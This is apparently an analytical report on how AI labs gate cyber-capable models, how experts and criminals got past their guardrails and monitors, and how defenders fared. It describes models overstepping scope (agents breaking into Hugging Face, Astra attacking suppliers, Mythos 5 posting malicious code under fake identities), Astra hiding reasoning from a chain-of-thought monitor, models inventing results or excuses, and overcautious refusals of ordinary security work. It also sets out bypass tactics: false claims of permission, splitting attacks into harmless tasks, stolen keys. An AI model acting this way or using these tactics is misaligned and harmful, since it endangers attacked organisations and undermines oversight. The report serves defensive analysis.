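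The test also measures only willingness to comply, so a model that agreed to every request but wrote broken code could in principle score very well. A high score counts as good here only because OpenAI assumes the user is authorised. It is therefore no evidence that GPT-5.6-Cyber can distinguish defenders from attackers.

GPT-5.5-Cyber turned down more than two in five requests in the August test, although OpenAI had described it in May as its most permissive level of access, for vetted specialists doing authorised work. OpenAI says it trained the successor partly because researchers kept getting refusals.

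### Where the general model did as well or better

The August results are mixed on the models' skill, as opposed to their willingness. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits in a test called ExploitGym, and at finding zero-days and judging their severity.

It did worse in a test where models had to find vulnerabilities in a code project and write them up. OpenAI attributes this to reports that were sometimes too short and lacked detail. It also did worse on ExploitBench, where the model has to turn a flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into a full exploit. ExploitBench leaves more of Chrome's defences on than ExploitGym does and gives the model less information about the flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access performed best under the standard limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600.

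With the same Blue access, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 98% of the advanced requests in the completion test but beat the specialist model at writing Chrome exploits in a benchmark, so it clearly has the skill despite its refusals. OpenAI doesn't explain the different results. One possible reason is that the benchmark tasks look like exercises, while the requests in the completion test look more like real attacks.

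The newest pair of models looks similar. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of Linux. Of those, 588 were previously unknown. This was more than five times as many as in a July study, but that study used GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the cyber training from that of a newer generation of models.

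GPT-6 Cyber is more fairly compared with GPT-6 Astra, the general model OpenAI built it on. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber does better on most cyber tasks. Riley reports that Irregular, an outside security lab, tested both and found them broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long, multi-step tasks. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges. If Irregular is right, vetting for GPT-6 Cyber mostly controls who gets a model that refuses fewer cyber requests.

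### The promises of August and September, and the table of November

In its August announcement, OpenAI described Blue as a way to get "frontier general-purpose models" with guardrails suited to defensive work. It also said both Blue and Red were available to approved individuals as well as organisations.

Astra, OpenAI's next model, complicated this. A few days earlier, the company had announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the level above High. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. When Astra came out in September, OpenAI kept its strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*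 (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI would eventually allow trusted Daybreak users more advanced uses too.

On 5 November, OpenAI said it was extending early access to Astra through Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. According to a mid-November help page, the company was still working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. This is how access stood in late November, excluding GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI is retiring.

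| Model | Without Daybreak | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard guardrails | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard guardrails | Standard guardrails, unless the user's organisation has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard guardrails | Standard guardrails | Reduced refusals |
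| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

On GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, users with Blue access get the same guardrails as someone who has just signed up. An individual can show a passport, buy a security key and pass OpenAI's review without getting looser guardrails on that model.

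Red would solve this, but individuals can no longer apply for it, though OpenAI says some may have it as an exception. An independent researcher who wants reduced refusals has to use an older or smaller model such as GPT-6 Sol. If that model behaves like GPT-5.6 Sol did in August, it will still refuse nearly all advanced requests.

OpenAI never promised that Blue would cover every future model, and it set no deadline when it said "eventually". The models it named in August still have reduced refusals under Blue. It has kept part of the September promise, because Red organisations and their employees with Blue access now get Astra with reduced refusals. But Blue no longer gives individuals what the August announcement advertised, and the line about individuals in Red was out of date within four months.

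Presumably OpenAI trusts its checks on individuals enough for a High model but not for a Critical one. That seems to me a sensible judgment of the risk, and it is consistent with Anthropic's decision to limit exploit development to organisations. It is much less consistent with April's argument that nobody should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. OpenAI's approach was supposed to reach defenders that a closed list wasn't, such as a lone researcher who finds a flaw like React2Shell.

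### What an approved account proves

Vetting connects a request to a person or company OpenAI can identify. If someone with an approved account attacks a hospital, OpenAI can close the account, keep that person from coming back under the same name, and tell the police who they are. Most people with a career to lose won't take that risk. Vetting also lets OpenAI loosen or tighten guardrails for each account. For example, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

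None of this proves that the target belongs to the user. OpenAI approves people and organisations before anyone has named a target. Members have to agree to its Cyber Abuse Policy, which forbids dual-use work without the owner's permission or beyond what the owner permitted. The policy gives OpenAI grounds to punish an attacker afterwards, but it doesn't help the model recognise a false claim of permission.

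OpenAI's best technical reply is that GPT-6 Cyber sticks to the targets it is given. The company tested this by giving the model a hard task alongside other services that were easy to break into. Attacking any of those services counted as leaving the agreed scope. GPT-6 Cyber left the scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With safety instructions added, GPT-6 Cyber's rate fell to zero.

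This is an improvement, and OpenAI had good reason to want it. In July, agents in its own test environments had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while working on a task. Vetting users would not have prevented this, because no user had asked for the break-in. But the user sets the scope, so if an attacker lists a victim's server as an authorised target, a model that stays in scope will attack it.

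A second gap is that OpenAI vets the organisation, which then chooses which employees get access. Suppose OpenAI approves 300 organisations with 20 users each, and one user in 1,000 would misuse the access. Six of the 6,000 users would then be dangerous, even if all the organisations were honest. To address this, OpenAI lets owners restrict Daybreak to particular roles, and it monitors how people use it. Monitoring is more useful against a dishonest insider, who probably already has the right role.

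Thieves can also take over an honest user's account. To its credit, OpenAI requires hardware keys, which make this much harder and which most online services don't require. But hardware keys protect the sign-in, and an intruder who controls a user's computer may be able to use a session that is already open. Programs usually connect to the API with a secret string called an API key, which works for anyone who steals it unless something else limits its use. Restricting GPT-6 Cyber to approved networks deals with this, because the thief would also need to send requests from inside the customer's network. OpenAI's help pages mention the network rule only for GPT-6 Cyber. GPT-5.6-Cyber is open to every Red organisation and completes 95% of advanced requests, so a stolen Red login would still be very useful to an attacker.

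The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for individuals and removed access from the affected Blue accounts. It apologised and invited those users to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access. It didn't publish how many accounts were affected, or whether anyone had been wrongly approved because of the fault. Losing access in the middle of investigating a break-in was probably worse for an honest researcher than a few refusals.

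OpenAI doesn't present vetting as proof of good intentions, and in August it conceded that models with reduced guardrails carry extra risks, both from misuse and from the models' own behaviour. It argued that getting them to defenders was worth those risks. Part of its reasoning dates from February, when it predicted that many companies would soon offer models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, admitting a few of them by mistake does little harm compared with turning away thousands of defenders.

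That argument works well for Blue and the older models. It is much weaker for a model that can do things no freely available model can, because an attacker admitted by mistake would gain a new ability. OpenAI's access rules roughly reflect this difference, with the strictest checks on GPT-6 Cyber. But defenders outside the approved organisations have to wait until a model's abilities are no longer unusual before they can use it with fewer refusals, and by then attackers may have an equally capable model.

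## Expert tests of the public guardrails, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

Vetting matters only while the public model's guardrails hold. The best public evidence of how well they hold comes from skilled testers who try to break them and report the results to the company.

AISI, the British testing body, examined GPT-5.5's guardrails around the time of its release in April 2026. The Decoder reports that AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal bypass, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks the model carries out on its own. For someone with AISI's expertise, six hours of work would therefore have unlocked about as much hacking ability as the early version of Mythos Preview had.

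OpenAI responded with several updates, but AISI couldn't check how well the final guardrails worked because of a configuration problem in the deployed version.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company extended GPT-5.6's guardrails to cover universal bypasses found by its own automated attacks. Anthropic's Fable 5 seems to have been harder to break than GPT-5.5, since Anthropic reported only that AISI made progress towards a universal bypass in a brief test.

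These results did not surprise the companies. OpenAI thinks any model of this kind probably has some universal bypasses, and tries to make them slow and expensive to find.

### What "Critical" means

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and developers. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. Under the definition in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

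Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, the test of writing Chrome exploits, is the most impressive result but also the least reliable. OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra wrote far more working exploits for these than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and while doing so it found and used two zero-days.

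OpenAI's experts also gave Astra two real, widely used targets, a browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. The experts then realised this copy lacked some of the defences in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

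The outside lab Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a "meaningful risk to real-world systems".

One browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, so the rating was probably somewhat cautious in September. Caution made sense because tests like these show only the minimum a model can do, and another team with more time or better tools might get more out of it.

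### The guardrails OpenAI added

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the guardrails. It put much of the extra work into the model's trained refusals, whereas for GPT-5.6 it had concentrated on the systems around the model.

Someone who asks the public version of Astra for an exploit first has to get past the model's refusals. While the model writes its answer, classifiers also check patterns in its internal activity for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. If they find any, the system pauses the answer while a second check determines whether to block it. Another fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity and sends them to a slower model, which compares the answer with OpenAI's list of threats.

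OpenAI also watches the account over time. For high-risk users, its monitors now analyze more than one conversation at once, to catch attackers who split a job across several. If an account looks suspicious, OpenAI can monitor it more closely, restrict it, tell the user to apply for trusted access, or ban them. It can also switch Astra to a stricter setting for that account, which makes the model refuse most of the dual-use work it would normally help with.

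This setting partly solves the problem of identical requests by considering each account's history. Two people can send the same words and get different answers if one of them tried to break into a bank's systems last week. Unlike vetting, which grants extra access, this setting starts accounts with ordinary access and can remove some of it. But an attacker with a new account has no history to judge.

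The stricter setting can also affect legitimate users. OpenAI lists repeated attempts to chain exploits together as one warning sign, but many penetration testers do this routinely. OpenAI concedes that acting against whole accounts is a "coarse tool" in this field.

Another new system is designed to detect harm that the model causes without being asked. It monitors Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the working notes the model writes before it answers, and can stop a task that seems to go beyond the user's instructions. It may also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

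OpenAI found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But in late September, the AI Security Institute found that, in its simulations, Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### How the guardrails did under attack

In OpenAI's main test of attempts to bypass the guardrails, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% confidence intervals are 88% to 94% for Astra and 54% to 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so chance can't explain the gap.

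The comparison favors Astra, though, because OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that AI attackers had written to beat earlier GPT models. Those models were bound to do badly, and Astra would presumably also score lower on prompts written to beat it. To make the test fairer, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had not been used in Astra's training.

The test also covered only the model's trained refusals, with the classifiers and monitors turned off. A prompt that succeeded in this test might still fail against the public version, so the 8.5% success rate does not estimate how often real attackers succeed.

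OpenAI also tested the complete system against cyber bypasses that people had already reported, along with systematic variations on them. None produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench. OpenAI then used automated attackers to look for new bypasses. They found some that got Astra to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against those.

Much of the automated attackers' work used Astra's chain of thought and OpenAI's internal rules for its guardrails, which outsiders don't have. The attackers also had a lot of computing power. One part of the effort used about 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip, counting only the time spent running Astra. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost $300,000, which a government or a successful ransomware gang could afford but a teenager could not.

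Four private firms also attacked the guardrails. They couldn't read Astra's chain of thought, but OpenAI told them which stage had blocked each attempt, information an ordinary user wouldn't get. None found a bypass that met OpenAI's criteria.

Those criteria were fairly demanding. The bypass had to unlock things that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then used ExploitBench to measure how much of the model's skill survived. That is sensible, because a bypass that gets a model to cooperate can also make it worse at the task. But it means the firms may have got some forbidden answers that didn't count. OpenAI's account doesn't name the firms or give the hours they spent, so nobody can compare their result with AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5.

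The same document includes a rare measurement of how often the guardrails block defenders. In OpenAI's tests of defensive work, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit with the public guardrails and 92% with the looser Daybreak Blue settings. The public guardrails therefore seem to work very well against people who ask plainly, many of whom are defenders.

### Zero Energy, with the guardrails off

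Tests of guardrails measure how hard it is to get in. AISI's network test of December measured what an attacker would find inside.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than the network from the spring tests and no deliberately planted way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

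AISI turned off the cyber guardrails and let the models work without human help. The table's figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

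GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. That is a small sample, but the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate is still 76% to 100%. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier simulated networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

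The test was easier than a real break-in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed the model during the 15 hours it spent on the attack.

Even so, AISI said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results also fill a gap in the September evidence, which mostly covered breaking into single programs and devices, whereas Zero Energy required a full attack on a company.

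These are public models, so only the guardrails stop an ordinary customer from using this skill, and a bypass is more valuable than it was in the spring. In April, experts took six hours to bypass the guardrails on a model that could get through a poorly defended network in two runs out of ten. A complete bypass of GPT-6.2 Astra would give an attacker a model that gets through a much better defended network nearly every time, for less than the price of a hotel room in London. The newer Astra also did the job almost three times as fast as the one OpenAI had released in September, so the guardrails have to keep improving to keep the risk from rising.

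### What a bypass costs

Someone has found a way past at least some of the guardrails on every model discussed here. AISI got past those on GPT-5.5, Amazon's researchers got past part of Fable 5's, and OpenAI's own attackers got past those on GPT-5.6 and Astra. These results could be taken to mean that guardrails don't work. If a determined expert can always get past them, the public tier gives that expert the same access as the restricted tier.

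OpenAI replies that it matters how hard the guardrails are to bypass. Like a bank vault, they need to hold for longer than an attacker can go unnoticed, not indefinitely.

The public guardrails seem to have become harder to get past. Outsiders needed six hours to break through GPT-5.5's, while four firms with inside information found nothing that qualified against Astra. The tests had different rules and testers, so they don't show how much harder it has become, but it would be surprising if the extra training had achieved nothing.

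A higher price helps less when an attacker can reuse the bypass more often. Suppose an expert charges a hypothetical $100 an hour, and each attack then costs $168 to run, as in AISI's test. The table shows the total cost per attack.

| Time to find the bypass | It works for one attack | It works for 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $768 | $174 |
| 200 hours | $20,168 | $368 |

If OpenAI shuts down a bypass after one attack, making the bypass harder to find raises the cost per attack from $768 to $20,168. If the bypass works for 100 attacks before OpenAI shuts it down, the same improvement adds only $194 per attack. Stronger guardrails and faster detection are therefore worth much more together than either is alone. OpenAI has a team on call at all hours to investigate new bypasses, and that team may be as important as the jump from 59% to 91.5%.

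Even a cost of $20,168 won't deter a gang that expects a $1 million ransom, but it would deter people who are merely curious. It would also slow the gang down, giving OpenAI more time to spot it.

Faster models are harder to catch because shorter attacks give monitors fewer chances to detect them. Suppose a monitor has a 20% chance of detecting an attack in any given hour, independent of the other hours. It will catch about 97% of attacks that last 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, but only about 69% of attacks as short as the model's fastest run. Both figures are probably too high, since a monitor that misses the first hour may well miss the rest for the same reason. Shorter attacks would still be harder to catch.

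Astra is far better at hacking than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's misuse monitor for Astra performed only about as well in offline tests as the one for GPT-5.5. This also weakens the case for relying on monitoring.

Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. That monitor then caught far fewer of the successful attacks, even though OpenAI hadn't asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every one. Companies should therefore probably rely more on monitoring a model's actions than its chain of thought.

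### What expert hours leave out

A figure like "six hours" or "1,000 hours" comes from one group working under particular conditions. Real attackers differ from that group in some ways that would raise the number and in others that would lower it.

Most criminals are much less skilled at breaking guardrails than AISI's researchers, who do it as a job. A beginner might not find in a year what those researchers found in six hours. Company testers also often get extra information, such as which layer blocked them, and presumably don't lose their accounts for sending a hundred forbidden requests, as an attacker might.

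On the other hand, a test ends when the time or money runs out, while attackers can keep going for as long as they like. Attackers also far outnumber testers. If 5,000 people each spend one evening trying to break a popular model, they put in more hours than any test described here, though most of those hours will be unproductive. Only one of them has to succeed, because others can copy a bypass. The second attacker to use it may need no skill, which is why Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a higher score to a technique that is already public.

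Searching for universal bypasses is a good way to find the worst failures. But like Fable 5's launch tests, it can miss narrow bypasses that would be enough for a single break-in.

The hours an expert needs to find a bypass may soon be the wrong measure of a guardrail's strength. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute published an automated method that generates universal bypasses against the best-defended systems. When software does the searching, attackers are limited by their budget and by how many attempts they can make before the company closes their accounts. This makes account controls more important, because a program that needs thousands of attempts is easier to notice than an expert who needs 20.

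Better tests would report the testers' experience and access, how many attempts they made, when the company would have caught them, and how well the model still worked after the bypass. OpenAI took a step in that direction by using ExploitBench to measure how much skill the model kept after a bypass.

Outsiders can run such tests only if the company gives them access before release. In September, Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time. The model was Mythos 5.1, which shares its weights with the public Fable 5.1.

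## Attackers who tell the model they are authorised

AISI's experts needed six hours to find a way past GPT-5.5's guardrails. Real attackers often don't need such expertise, according to *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026) by Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence team. Talos read what attackers had typed into commercial AI tools and found that many had simply told the model they had permission.

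### The prompt logs

AI coding tools log prompts on the user's own computer. The attackers exposed their logs online by mistake, as Nick Biasini of Talos explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The logs came from machines running Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and the coding tool Cursor.

Talos's main finding is that attackers usually got the model to comply just by claiming to have permission. It calls the collection "a significant corpus" but doesn't give the number of logs, the model versions or how often the models refused, so "usually" could mean 55% of attempts or 95%. The logs may overstate how often attackers succeed, because someone who gave up after the first refusal would leave little in them. But attackers who leave their logs on the open internet are presumably not the most skilled, and better ones may get further.

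Some records don't include the attacker's conversation with the model. In one case, an operator who was probably a French speaker used an AI tool to turn public research on React2Shell into a program that broke into servers and collected passwords, access keys and source code. The target list had 9,180 hosts, and the stolen files appear to come from 54 of them. Talos rates the operator as a novice-to-intermediate programmer. It recovered the operator's instructions and tools but not the chat, so it is unclear whether the model ever refused, or what the operator said if it did.

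### What a claim of permission achieved

One operator, a speaker of Brazilian Portuguese, ran a set of 64 sessions. The model refused to run somebody else's exploit against a live website and asked for written authorisation. It also declined to build a fake HR page for stealing passwords. In other sessions, the operator wrote things like "it's my own site", and the model attacked logins and worked around a website's firewall. One log records about 1.9 million password guesses, none of which worked.

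Talos couldn't tell whether the operator was a criminal. The operator called the work a penetration test, used a test environment and had a report with a security company's name on it, but also acknowledged that one server wasn't part of the target and later tried passwords on it. A classifier given a single message is very unlikely to settle a question that professional investigators couldn't settle after reading 64 sessions.

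In another case, an attacker who knew little about programming asked for a tool to test a home network against floods of traffic. The model asked about the targets, accepted the answers and wrote the tool. The model objected repeatedly once it emerged that the attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, but by then the attacker already had the basic tool.

A claim can also lead a model to reverse a correct refusal. The operator of a bulk-mail scheme wanted to send messages to tens of millions of addresses, and the model at first called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator replied that the addresses belonged to former users of a website the operator ran, the model dropped its objection and invented an explanation for why the files carried the names of other companies' products.

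Google has seen the same behaviour as a provider. An attacker asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a system they had already broken into, and Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a hacking contest, got useful answers, and kept using that claim for several weeks.

Some refusals held. When a user with no apparent authorisation asked for tests of a company's systems, the model warned that this would be illegal and asked for a link to a bug bounty programme or a written scope. In another exchange it agreed to confirm flaws by reading data but not by changing anything on a live system. At other times, the model complied once the user repeated the words "bug bounty".

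Honest testers also tell the model they are authorised. Talos found one apparently legitimate researcher whose instructions to the model listed which systems a private bounty programme allowed them to test, which it excluded and how much it paid for each kind of flaw. The model cooperated throughout, and the researcher collected more than 40 findings. A model that ignored claims of permission would have been useless to this researcher.

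### Why the claim is worth so little

Of the 1,000 people in the running example who request the React2Shell exploit, 990 are defenders and ten are attackers. Suppose the model helps only those who say they have permission, and 60% of the defenders say this. At first, this rule might stop most of the attackers. Once all the attackers learn to make the claim, the rule stops none of them and blocks the 396 defenders who didn't think to make it. Ten of the 604 people who now make the claim are attackers, or 1.7%, compared with 1% of everyone who asked, so someone who claims permission is slightly more likely to be an attacker than the average requester.

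An attacker can claim to be authorised as easily as a real tester can. An AI company can get better evidence by vetting users outside the conversation, and a model could perhaps check a few claims itself. A public bug bounty lists the systems that outsiders may test, so a model with web access could look for the target on the list. But much penetration testing is done under private contracts, which the model couldn't look up.

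Even a real bounty payment is weak evidence of good intentions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who broke into and extorted two companies and claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them.

Biasini told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do this work for a living. In IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, he found it hard to see how to support those people while keeping criminals out.

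### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known attacker to pose as a defender was a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

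The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing. They then left most of the work to Claude, which mapped networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

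Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. This is a rough measure of labour, based on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several per second. The attackers still chose the targets and decided which data to keep. Claude also made their job harder by exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing them, such as by reporting passwords that didn't work.

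The cover story worked long enough for the group to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified victims where it thought this appropriate. By then the group had already stolen data, so monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent it.

This was a surprise at the time. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had found no evidence that the company's models gave attackers new offensive abilities. The group mostly used existing open-source programs that penetration testers use, but it had built software that let Claude run them in sequence against many targets at once.

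### Harmful work in harmless parts

That software also broke each attack into small tasks that an administrator might routinely do, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the part of the model doing it didn't have the wider context.

Talos describes a similar design in Hephaestus, a toolkit that automated break-ins from start to finish. It divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents with separate roles and gave none of them the full goal. Its operators broke into a series of systems, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that a model had refused anything.

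Attackers can defeat a guardrail that judges one request at a time by splitting their work into smaller tasks. A stricter classifier doesn't help much, because each task is harmless when an administrator requests it. The evidence of an attack is in how the tasks fit together and whose systems they touch, so a provider has to look across many requests.

Counting suspicious techniques isn't enough either. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 for how worrying its use of AI was. The 2025 espionage group scored 100 and used 30 distinct attack techniques. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out because its agent chained the techniques together and acted on the results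 by itself. Anthropic is therefore developing ways to detect long sequences of autonomous steps.

The same study found that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the researchers included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail. But they saw more users with low or moderate skill asking for help inside networks they had already entered, whereas earlier users had mostly wanted help with preparation.

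Monitoring an account's history works badly when the attacker is using someone else's account. Anthropic reports that a lone hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, mixing the attack traffic with the real owners' traffic. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. Such an attack may look to a monitor like a small change in an established customer's behaviour.

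An attacker can also divide the work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. Each provider then sees only part of the operation, and no provider sees the work done by a model running on the attacker's own computer. One Spanish-speaking attacker in the Talos logs spent a long time arguing with a model that refused, then switched to one without guardrails and went on to copy a database with records of more than 1,300 users.

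### What Anthropic found in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had found every class of attacker it investigated using the methods of the 2025 campaign. Its report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

One was the work of a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected to Ukraine. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products couldn't detect it. Another group, which included two Chinese undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product. The hacktivist with the stolen keys was one French-speaking person who targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations and broke into at least 14.

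So less than a year later, one motivated person could run an operation that had looked like the work of a well-funded state in 2025. The attacks mostly relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched systems. The main change was that each one took less labour.

Anthropic picked these cases as the most notable, and they don't indicate how common such attacks are. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gave no overall figures on the scale of misuse. It also couldn't describe attackers it hadn't caught.

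### Whether an attacker has bypassed one of the 2026 tiers

None of the attacks that Talos and Anthropic describe is a confirmed bypass of Fable 5, Mythos 5 or OpenAI's vetted tiers. The attackers in all of Anthropic's cyber cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and says their safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber work.

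This is encouraging but not very strong evidence. Because of its June launch and the recall, Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two months of the period. Attackers were also doing well with weaker models, so many of them had little reason to try to get around Fable 5's stricter guardrails. In May, before Fable 5 came out, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI.

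The fallback for requests that Fable 5 blocks is also an Opus model, from a family that other attackers have already misused.

OpenAI's public tier is harder to judge because Talos found logs from Codex but doesn't identify the models or account settings behind them. If some of those attackers used a recent public model with its standard guardrails, a plain claim of permission may have been enough to get past the guardrails. But they may equally have used an older model.

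Mythos 5 caused trouble outside a test environment in July, though no attacker was behind it. During an AISI evaluation, it used fake identities to submit malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

At least one criminal group has tried to access a restricted model. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking actor who had previously stolen data from hotel booking and financial technology platforms. The actor broke into one AI vendor's test system, took its API keys, and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The stated aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released yet. The actor tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed.

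## Defenders who are refused, and the open-weight models they turn to

While some attackers got help just by claiming to have permission, many security professionals couldn't get Fable 5 to help with ordinary work. Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force team, wrote in the model's first days that it rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. The security researcher Matt Suiche found that asking it to "write secure code" set off the guardrails. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports both complaints. In *Mythos*, an article for the training institute SANS, O'Connor and Roccia say they were moved to Opus for asking tiny security questions, and for some questions that had nothing to do with security.

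These are a few people's impressions, and people rarely post about requests that went through. But they fit Anthropic's admission that the guardrails were stricter than ideal.

### What a refusal costs during an incident

In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's Talos team, Bianco (2026) argues that refusals do the most damage during a live attack. If a model won't unscramble malware or explain an exploit, the analyst has to do it by hand while the intruder keeps working. Bianco thinks the leading models used to be far enough ahead of the freely available alternatives to justify putting up with refusals. He thinks this is less true now, since newer models such as Fable have tighter guardrails and the alternatives have nearly caught up in reasoning.

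Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events that the intruder left behind. The responders wanted AI to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading models from commercial providers, but the providers' guardrails blocked their requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The responders then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. It is a Chinese open-weight model, which means anyone can download its files and run it.

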